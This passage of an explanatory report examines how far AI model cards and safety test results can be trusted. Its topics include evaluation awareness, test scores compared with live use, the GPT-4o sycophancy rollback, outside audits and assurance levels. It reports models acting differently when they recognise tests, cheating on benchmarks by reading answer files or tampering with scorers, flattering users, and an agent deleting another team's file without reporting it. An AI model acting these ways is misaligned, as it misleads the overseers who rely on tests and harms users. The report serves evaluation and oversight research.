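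Nayan and colleagues tried to separate awareness of being tested from sensitivity to format, using prompts that included real-use requests laid out like benchmark questions. On these prompts, the AUROC of one version of Google's Gemma 2 fell from 0.68 to 0.51, which is little better than guessing, so the model had mostly been recognising the layout. This distinction matters less to someone relying on a test score than it does for theories about what models understand, because a model that behaves differently whenever it sees a certain layout will produce misleading results whether or not it understands why.

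### What happens when the signs of a test change

When a model recognises that it is being tested, its score is misleading only if the model also behaves differently. Li and colleagues point out that the difference could go either way. The model might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it assumes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In tests of ability, it might underperform on purpose or cheat.

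The framing experiment by Nayan and colleagues shows how hard it is to predict whether models will behave better or worse in tests than in use. Telling models that a grader would assess the answer reduced average compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 13.2%, which fits the worry that models behave better under observation. But telling them that the situation was real reduced it even more, to 12.2%. Nayan and colleagues conclude that benchmark results are likely to overstate safety in use. Their averages don't clearly support this, since the plain benchmark prompts led to more harmful answers than the prompts that described the situation as real.

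One explanation is that models respond more carefully when something seems to be at stake, whether a grade or a real person. A further experiment on one small model supports this. Across 2,587 pairs of prompts, firm refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when the task was described as hypothetical instead of real. Outright compliance hardly changed, and most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. But a model may not treat a situation as real just because it is told so, and nearly all of these models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

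Researchers can intervene in the model's internal activity instead of changing the prompt. They find a pattern of activity that is stronger when the model is being tested, suppress it, and run the same prompt again. If the model then behaves differently, clues that it was being tested were probably affecting its behaviour.

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview includes experiments of this kind. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that suppressing the patterns linked to evaluation awareness increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. At least some of the model's good behaviour in those tests therefore seems to have depended on recognising that it was being tested, which would make the ordinary misuse scores somewhat optimistic.

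The effect differs between models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes earlier work by Abdelnabi and Salem, who found that similar interventions changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts and in different directions. Tampering with a network may also disrupt it in ways unrelated to tests. To check for this, Nayan and colleagues made both targeted and random changes to small Gemma models, and only the targeted changes affected the three tasks they measured. This is good evidence of cause and effect in those models, but not of how large the effect would be in a frontier model.

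If Larch-3 recognised every prompt in its suite as a test, its 1,000 clean answers would still put an upper bound of 0.3% on its violation rate, but only in conversations it took for tests. In the note it added to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI therefore advises readers to consider the absence of failures together with the company's findings on evaluation awareness.

### Attempts to correct for awareness

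The most direct remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. This is especially difficult for AI agents, because a test must supply realistic responses from the tools they use. Testers can't run an unreleased agent on live systems, so Williams and colleagues used another AI model to imitate the tools' responses, drawing on about 120,000 records of work by OpenAI staff. They then showed a judge model a real run and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. At first, the judge wrongly picked the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

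Refining the simulation stops clumsy imitation tools from revealing the test, but it does not guarantee that a later model will mistake the simulation for real use. The researchers refined it against a judge based on GPT-5.4, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that newer models are better at recognising tests. Developers would therefore have to repeat the check with each new model.

Tests built from real conversations avoid many of the clues. OpenAI takes a conversation between a user and an older model, cuts it off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. In these tests of GPT-5.2, all three signs of awareness appeared at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, whereas the rates in traditional tests had often differed from real use by a factor of hundreds. OpenAI also uses these tests to forecast misbehaviour after release.

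Their main weakness is that they can miss rare events. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a sample of a million would have only about a 10% chance of containing. Old conversations also contain few examples of what people will try once a model has new abilities. OpenAI therefore describes the method as a complement to its targeted tests, which remain the better way to look for dangers that rarely occur naturally.

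Examining internal activity can reveal awareness of being tested that doesn't appear in the text the model generates, though it doesn't make the test more realistic. It also lets a developer run a test with and without the signal and report the difference. Of the three remedies, only this one directly estimates how much awareness changed a particular result, and the estimate depends on the quality of the probe. Nayan and colleagues cite work by Devbunova showing that ordinary probes mainly detect a prompt's format, and that researchers have to vary format and context separately to find anything more.

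Researchers do not normally know for certain when a model has silently recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses a model built for research, with a marker that labels each case, so that researchers can check their detection methods against a known answer.

Even a reliable detector would not provide a simple correction for safety scores. Nayan and colleagues compared their measures of awareness across models and found that only one of 15 pairs of measures was significantly related. A model that was good at spotting tests did not necessarily have a strong internal signal or change its behaviour much. A developer therefore has to repeat the comparison for each test that matters, rather than measure awareness once and subtract a fixed amount from every result. Outsiders who can reach a model only through its public interface can't run the comparison,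 so they depend on the developer to run it and publish the results.

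## Card results compared with behaviour after release

The most direct way to check a model card is to compare it with the model's behaviour after release. Outsiders can rarely do this because the developer holds the users' conversations. OpenAI has published enough test scores and measurements from live use to allow a partial comparison for some of its models.

### From single prompts to conversations

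OpenAI's older content test consisted mainly of single, fairly direct requests for forbidden material. The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, August 2025) described this test as relatively saturated and said OpenAI would soon stop publishing the results. The card also included a harder test set, Production Benchmarks, made up of multi-turn conversations that resemble real use.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published two days earlier, gives results on both sets for GPT-4o, the model that GPT-5 replaced in ChatGPT. Each figure is the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's rules.

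| Self-harm test | GPT-4o | o4-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older set, intent and instructions combined | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Newer set, intent | 84.9% | 86.2% | 95.0% |
| Newer set, instructions | 73.5% | 90.1% | 91.0% |

The Raine lawsuit against OpenAI gives GPT-4o's scores as 100% and 73.5%. Both numbers are correct, but they cover different categories. The 100% covers both users who express an intent to harm themselves and users who ask for instructions. The 73.5%, from a newer test set, covers only requests for instructions. GPT-4o scored 84.9% on intent in the newer set, so a combined score would fall between 73.5% and 84.9%, depending on how many conversations each category contains.

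The gap is still large, and changing the test also reversed a ranking. GPT-4o was half a point ahead of gpt-oss-120b on the older set, but on the newer one it was 10 points behind on intent and more than 17 behind on instructions, so the older scores would have been almost no help to someone choosing a model for a counselling service.

This test set is deliberately difficult. OpenAI later used it for GPT-6 Astra and warned that its error rates do not represent ordinary use. The result therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o mishandled a quarter of its users' conversations about self-harm.

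### Mental health and simulated users

OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5 card that it was still working on ways to measure emotional dependency and mental distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced two such tests in October. The mental health test covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the emotional reliance test covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI compared the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with a 3 October update developed with more than 170 mental health experts.

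The August model scored 27.3% on mental health and 50.7% on emotional reliance, compared with 92.6% and 97.6% for the October model. OpenAI ran these tests on the August model only in retrospect, so the August card had no scores for what turned out to be the default model's two weakest areas.

The size of the improvement is less certain. OpenAI built these tests, like the rest of the set, around its existing models' failures, which puts the August model at a disadvantage. The scores also changed sixteen days later, when OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave new figures for both versions.

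| Model | Card | Self-harm, intent | Self-harm, instructions | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August | October | 87.4% | 80.5% | 27.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 Instant, August | November | 89.3% | 85.8% | 25.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 Instant, October | October | 93.3% | 89.0% | 92.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5 Instant, October | November | 89.3% | 94.3% | 94.4% | 98.6% |
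| GPT-5.1 Instant | November | 90.9% | 95.0% | 88.3% | 94.5% |

The August model's score for emotional reliance was 18 points higher on the November card than on the October card, without any new release. A reader who compared its October score with GPT-5.1's November score would have overstated the improvement by 18 points.

All these tests graded a single reply to a fixed conversation. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) added tests with simulated users, who react to the model's answers and can take a long conversation in different directions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) repeated the tests in May. The table gives the March score first and the May score second.

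| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 83.2% / 81.8% | 94.5% / 97.6% | 84.5% / 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 100% / 100% | 95.2% / 99.2% | 92.0% / 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.5% / 100% | 99.2% / 99.5% | 91.1% / 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | – / 99.9% | – / 96.3% | – / 91.3% |

OpenAI introduced the simulations partly because models had saturated some earlier tests, but the new mental health test was close to saturated within two months. Scores on the self-harm test still had room to improve. Since OpenAI counts messages, GPT-5.5 Instant's score of 91.3% means that about one message in 11 broke the rules in these adversarial conversations.

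### When tests and live use disagree

OpenAI also measures failures in live use. Before a full release, it gives a new model to a small share of users and compares the results with those of the current model in an A/B test. Its fixed tests are closer to a worst case. Many are very long conversations in which an older model has already behaved badly, and the new model has to write the next reply.

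Test and live results sometimes moved in opposite directions. GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than its predecessor on the mental health test but slightly better in live use. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse on the emotional reliance test but improved in live use, and OpenAI reported that improvement with high statistical confidence. For the other two combinations of model and topic, test and live results moved in the same direction.

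GPT-5.3 Instant scored 89.5% on the fixed self-harm conversations, down from 92.3% for GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm during live testing and promised to investigate the disparity. It reported much the same about GPT-5.5 Instant two months later.

That is weak reassurance, because such failures are rare and A/B tests are small. Williams and colleagues measured 5 self-harm failures per 100,000 answers for a related model, GPT-5.2 Thinking. If failures in use rose by the same proportion as on the fixed test, where they went from 7.7% to 10.5%, that rate would increase to about 7 per 100,000. OpenAI would need nearly three million answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

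The test may also be wrong. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced a score of 86.8% on the hate test to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. The score alone would have made the model seem more hateful than it was.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failure to catch a problem before release was an update to GPT-4o, rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025, that made the model markedly more sycophantic. Besides praising users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

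OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed its review. The fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could confirm their impression. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, who were not the problem here. OpenAI gave the fixed tests and the A/B test more weight than the expert testers' impression and released the update.

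The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because people often enjoy flattery. It also measured much the same thing as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had begun to use as a reward in training, which was whether users liked the answers. OpenAI believes that this new reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

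By Sunday 27 April, early use and user feedback had shown OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Live use revealed within days a problem the tests had missed, but only after the update had reached all of ChatGPT's GPT-4o users.

OpenAI then committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. It added sycophancy tests to its launch reviews, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to list known limitations when announcing updates, even minor ones. The promise to list limitations matters to anyone who relies on model cards, because OpenAI publishes system cards for big launches, and this was one of five major updates to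 GPT-4o since its launch a year earlier. OpenAI had not announced the update prominently because it expected the effects to be subtle.

The GPT-5 card, three months later, included a sycophancy test. GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, 64% lower than GPT-4o's 0.145. OpenAI had used a similar score as a reward in training, so a good result on the test alone would have been weak evidence. But the result agreed well with early live measurements, in which sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones.

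### An earlier case from hospitals

A hospital program had already performed well below its developer's documented results. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, provides a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic documented an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model would have raised an alert in 18% of stays, yet it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis.

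Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. In 2022 Epic revised the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data first.

Wong and colleagues could make this comparison because a hospital records both the model's predictions and what happened to each patient. A chatbot's developer has the conversation but usually doesn't know what the user did next.

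### Forecasts checked against use

In March 2026, OpenAI went beyond its difficult tests and tried to estimate how often users would encounter failures. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it had GPT-5.4 rewrite the final replies in recent GPT-5.2 conversations. It estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's answers would comply with the harassment policy, which means about 47 violations per 100,000 answers. Williams and colleagues later measured 63 per 100,000 in use. OpenAI had expected the real rate to be lower than its estimate because the estimate ignored the product's other safeguards.

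Williams and colleagues made forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared them with a sample of about 700,000 real conversations. They improved their method and revised the forecasts after the model's release, but did not look at the outcomes until the revised forecasts were final. The table compares some of these with GPT-5.4's failure rates on the difficult prompts.

| Category | Failures on difficult prompts | Forecast per 100,000 answers | Measured per 100,000 answers |
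|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 2.9% | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Help with nonviolent crime | 0.0% | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 1.3 | 4.6 |

No single factor can convert the difficult-prompt results into failure rates in use, because the test rate was about 350 times the real rate for self-harm but about 60 times for sexual content. GPT-5.4 had a perfect test score on nonviolent crime, yet in use it broke that policy about three times as often as the self-harm policy. Even a low rate can mean many failures. At the self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000, a service that produced 100 million answers a day would give 3,700 unsafe answers about self-harm each day.

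The forecasts were much closer, though they tended to be optimistic. Eight of the 11 forecasts for forbidden content were too low. They were better at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The forecasts got the direction right in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts got it right in seven. Both were wrong about sexual content in GPT-5.2, predicting a fall when the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

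Williams and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2, and it did surprisingly well. The forecasts beat this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories but were no better on the study's main measure of accuracy. In nine categories, the failure rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, which favours a guess of no change. The forecasts came closer in eight of the other 11 categories, where the rate changed more. They are still useful because developers most need warning of these larger changes.

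The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real product, which engineers may be able to reduce. Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that simulation can reveal new problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later simulated that model's release, their automated audit found it. But they already knew about this behaviour and it is fairly common, so this single result is weak evidence about whether simulation would reveal rarer ones.

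Outsiders can try a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using OpenAI's own recent data. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more often, which is better than chance but not good enough to settle a dispute over one model's safety.

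OpenAI has continued the practice, and its card for GPT-5.6 has a section on forecasts of changes in forbidden content. Because OpenAI published the forecasts before release, readers can later check whether they were right, which a score on a private test does not allow.

### What live data leaves out

Figures from live use also have gaps. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and other firms' products built on OpenAI's models. Someone with a shameful or dangerous problem might well choose a temporary chat, so the excluded conversations could be worse than the rest. A sample of ChatGPT conversations would also have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal test.

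An evaluator model judged the answers before and after release. If it consistently overlooks some kind of harm, the forecast and the measured rate will both be too low, but they may still match. Human complaints could expose the error, but people don't report every harm. If a chatbot persuades a user of a delusion, the user has no reason to complain, and someone who follows bad medical advice may never connect the advice with the result.

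Changes in the live failure rate can also be hard to explain. In the earlier GPT-5 releases, failure rates for a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. The mix of requests may have shifted, and OpenAI changed its system prompts during this period. A fall in failures after a release may therefore not be due to the new model.

It is even harder to tell what would have happened without the tests. If Larch finds and repairs a fault before release, the live data look the same as if the fault had never existed. A company could measure the benefit of testing directly only by giving some users a model that it had not tested or repaired, which would be reckless. The sycophancy case comes closest to a natural experiment, since OpenAI had no launch test for the problem in April 2025 and had one by August, when the live rate fell sharply. But OpenAI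 had also trained GPT-5 to flatter less, and the published figures don't show how much of the fall came from the training and how much from the test.

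## Outside checks on developers' test records

Only OpenAI can see the data behind its comparisons of tests with live use, and most results in model cards have the same weakness. Outsiders can run their own tests to see how the model behaves. By inspecting the developer's records, they can also learn how the developer arrived at its figures and what it did in response.

### The records behind a published figure

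An auditor checking Larch's "safe responses: 98%" would trace that row back to the 3,000 saved answers and forward to the decision to release the model. The auditor could find a different error or abuse in each part of the record.

| Record | What an auditor might discover |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Larch tested one version and released another |
| Prompts | Larch had trained the model on them, or many were rewordings of one request |
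| Settings | Larch ran the test with filters that some customers don't have |
| Full answers | The evaluator model misjudged them, or the tested model cheated |
| Scoring rules, with dates | Larch loosened the rules after seeing the results |
| Failed and repeated runs | Larch published the best of six |
| Dated release decision | Larch approved the release before the results came in, or knew about the 8% violation rate on privacy and did nothing |

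*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to make some of these checks more reliable. Testers can register their questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. Auditors can compare statistical patterns in the answers of the tested model and the released one to confirm that they are the same model.

Full answers matter because a model can get a good score by cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) covers 1,518 transcripts from 22 models attempting 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. The other passes came from cheating, such as searching the web for published solutions or reading the answer from the test's files. An inflated score on a hacking test can count against the developer, because it makes the model look more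 dangerous than it is.

Earlier reviews had found much less cheating. Kouremetis mentions that NIST found it in 0.3% of the logs from one cybersecurity benchmark. The two figures come from different runs, so they don't contradict each other, but reviewers can also miss cases. NIST warns that its transcript-analysis tool may have missed some, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its counts of cheating as lower bounds. If a developer keeps the transcripts, an auditor can search them again with a better tool.

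Showing that the record is complete is harder. If Larch had deleted five bad runs, the remaining files would still look consistent. An auditor could look for missing runs by comparing the logs with Larch's use of computing power, but Brundage and colleagues consider this technically difficult and expect auditors at the lower levels of assurance to trust a company's claim that its records are complete. They also propose that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors already do.

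### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor has verified rather than taken on trust.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off; its chain of thought; some internal documents | Differences between documents and actual practice; anything the company hides |
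| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and test logs; unredacted safety arguments; records of decisions; interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of all models; training data; internal messages about safety; continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
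| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; unannounced inspections; several independent audit teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 auditor would test Larch-2 with its own prompts and largely accept Larch's description of its procedures. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun some of Larch's tests and read its release checklists, and might well discover that the 98% came from the best of six runs. A high level means the auditor can be very confident in its conclusion, even if that conclusion is that the company's safeguards are poor.

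At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have, and the best work reached AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, but considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

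AAL-1 is a low bar, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that work at that level would not count as an audit under some standards in other industries. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They therefore know the practical difficulties well, but their employers would benefit from greater demand for audits.

An accurate audit can still mislead readers if it omits a riskier model that only the company's staff use, or if the company changes a filter soon after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to expire when those conditions change.

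### What evaluators should disclose about themselves

Readers also need to know about the evaluator. *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends that evaluators disclose:

- their expertise and background, which they can anonymise and combine to protect individuals' privacy
- what access they had to the system, and whether its safeguards were on
- how much time, money and computing power they had
- how they were chosen, who paid them and what incentives they had
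- whether anyone independent reviewed their methods.

Details about the testers' access can prevent serious misreadings of their results. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI states that it switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so the results do not describe the public product.

An evaluator's funding can be just as important. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the nonprofit evaluator took no money from AI developers in 2025 and had done no paid evaluations as of the policy's latest update. However, donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its 2025 revenue, and donations from OpenAI employees made up 6%. The donations came without conditions, and they don't show that Transluce is biased. But a reader who knew only that it took no company money would have a poor idea of its ties to the industry.

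### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, has done some of the most detailed outside checks. In October 2025, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models (METR, 2025). METR's reviewers read an unredacted draft, asked for more evidence and concluded that the redactions in the public version were, on balance, justified. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR had earlier said, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

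A later review shows that outside checks can benefit from access to internal records. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of its tests of the model's autonomy were saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial threshold was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met it.

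METR worked on its review from 6 March to 27 April 2026. Anthropic gave a small METR team the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from its internal monitoring, and let the team question staff in a shared chat channel. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several faults in the survey:

- The lowest probability that employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer.
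- Five employees initially chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, which could have put pressure on them to lower their estimates. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it received only summaries of the conversations.
- One of the five never directly answered the question, so it was wrong to report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.
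- The survey's title and introduction told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

A reader of the risk report could not have found most of these faults. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research.

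METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer, and wrote a second version of its review to account for the change. The public had already been using the model for months, so the review could improve the record but came too late to affect the decision to release. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, but it did not use it and removed nothing from the review. METR was free to tell people that a review was under way, which would have made a veto easy to notice. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive details but not block a whole review.

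METR also tries to help readers judge how much a redaction matters. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but not the companies'.

Outside review remains optional. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it had not done so.

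### Comparisons between companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies from A to F in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Three of the six indicators in the index's "risk assessment" category concern outside checks: independent review of the company's safety evaluations, external testing before release, and rewards for people who report vulnerabilities.

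OpenAI came first in this category because of its broader set of tests and its varied external testers. Its lead was small, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all received a C+. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D−, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F. The grades also cover the companies' own testing, so an F does not prove that a company had no outside testers.

Seven experts graded the nine companies using public documents and a survey that only five of the companies answered. The experts did not inspect test logs, so they could not check the companies' own figures. The institute also found that some companies' safety frameworks lacked truly independent audits, and it urged Google DeepMind and Meta to arrange them.

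Gray Swan, the security firm that tested GPT-6 Astra against prompt injection, runs its own tests and does not have to rely on companies' documents. On 1 December 2026 it launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website with results from 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan writes the tests, keeps the items private and publishes every result, so a developer can't leave out an unfavourable one.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark for reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of the task and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. For example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

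GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to the Ukrainian news article *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026). The article also mentions an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, so a high cheating rate may be a warning of misbehaviour on other tasks too.

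Each of these figures is an average over the 25 scenarios, so it doesn't show whether a model cheats rarely in all kinds of work or often in one. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, almost the same as Fable 5.2. Chance could explain the small gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 1.1%, but it could hardly explain the gap between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

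Gray Swan can show that a model cheats, but it can't tell from outside whether the developer knew about the cheating or what the developer tried to do about it.

### Money, access and licences

Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples from financial auditing of what can go wrong when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Making the fee independent of the findings isn't enough, because the auditor may still hope for more work. In other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees can count as a threat to the firm's independence. AI evaluators might struggle to stay below such a limit because there are so few leading developers. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to move away from having companies pay their own auditors.

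An evaluator that refuses payment from AI companies still depends on them for access, and may have little to evaluate without it. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. It took no fee for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, but its team spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of free credits.

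Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, the standard SecureBio used to describe its work, doesn't solve this problem. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, but Bak-Coleman objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that evaluators may soften their findings in order to be invited back. He illustrates this with an invented evaluator whose sister runs the company he is testing and offers him a job during the evaluation. The example shows a gap in the rules but isn't evidence that any real evaluator has exploited it. METR's criticism of the staff survey suggests that an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still be blunt, although readers can't know what other evaluators have withheld.

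Many of the people who understand these systems best have worked for AI companies or own shares in them, so stricter rules that excluded them all could leave too few auditors. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest barring the lead auditor from owning shares in the company but letting recent employees work on narrow technical questions if they disclose their interests.

Short access also limits what outside evaluators can find. SecureBio had 22 days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and was able to find and retest one fault, but an evaluator with a few weeks can easily miss a danger that takes skill or persistence to bring out. A report that evaluators found no evidence of danger is therefore much weaker after three weeks of testing than after a year.

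Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy laws and export controls restrict who may see certain data, and that an auditor working for several companies could pass on their secrets. But these reasons don't justify refusing all outside review. Auditors can work on company premises, use monitored computers or divide sensitive material among themselves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved have access to details of unreleased models, and they refer to the models by codenames.

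Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it started giving a METR team access similar to its own employees'. METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Such access could let evaluators check much of what they must take on trust under AAL-1. But the company still chooses its evaluators, and Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether the approach will create meaningful oversight.

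The day after Anthropic's announcement, Politico published a draft AI bill that the company had been circulating in the US Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to be licensed, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress.

Without a licensing system, a company can look for a lenient evaluator, and readers cannot easily recognise an incompetent one. Brundage and colleagues favour an accreditation programme and an oversight body that could revoke auditors' credentials, like the US board that supervises the auditors of public companies. But the field is small and its methods are still changing, so strict compulsory licensing could shut out capable newcomers or force everyone to use tests that soon become obsolete. Tiered licences would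 reduce that risk by letting a small specialist group test for biological hazards, for instance, without having to qualify to audit a whole company. Even a strong system has limits, since financial auditors in the United States still struggle with conflicts of interest despite the reforms that followed Enron.

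## How statutes and courts weigh test records

Auditors can confirm that a developer's figures are accurate, but they do not decide how much legal weight the figures carry. In a negligence case, a court decides whether the developer took reasonable care, while a regulator enforcing a statute checks whether the developer tested, recorded and published what the statute requires.

### Cost, risk and custom

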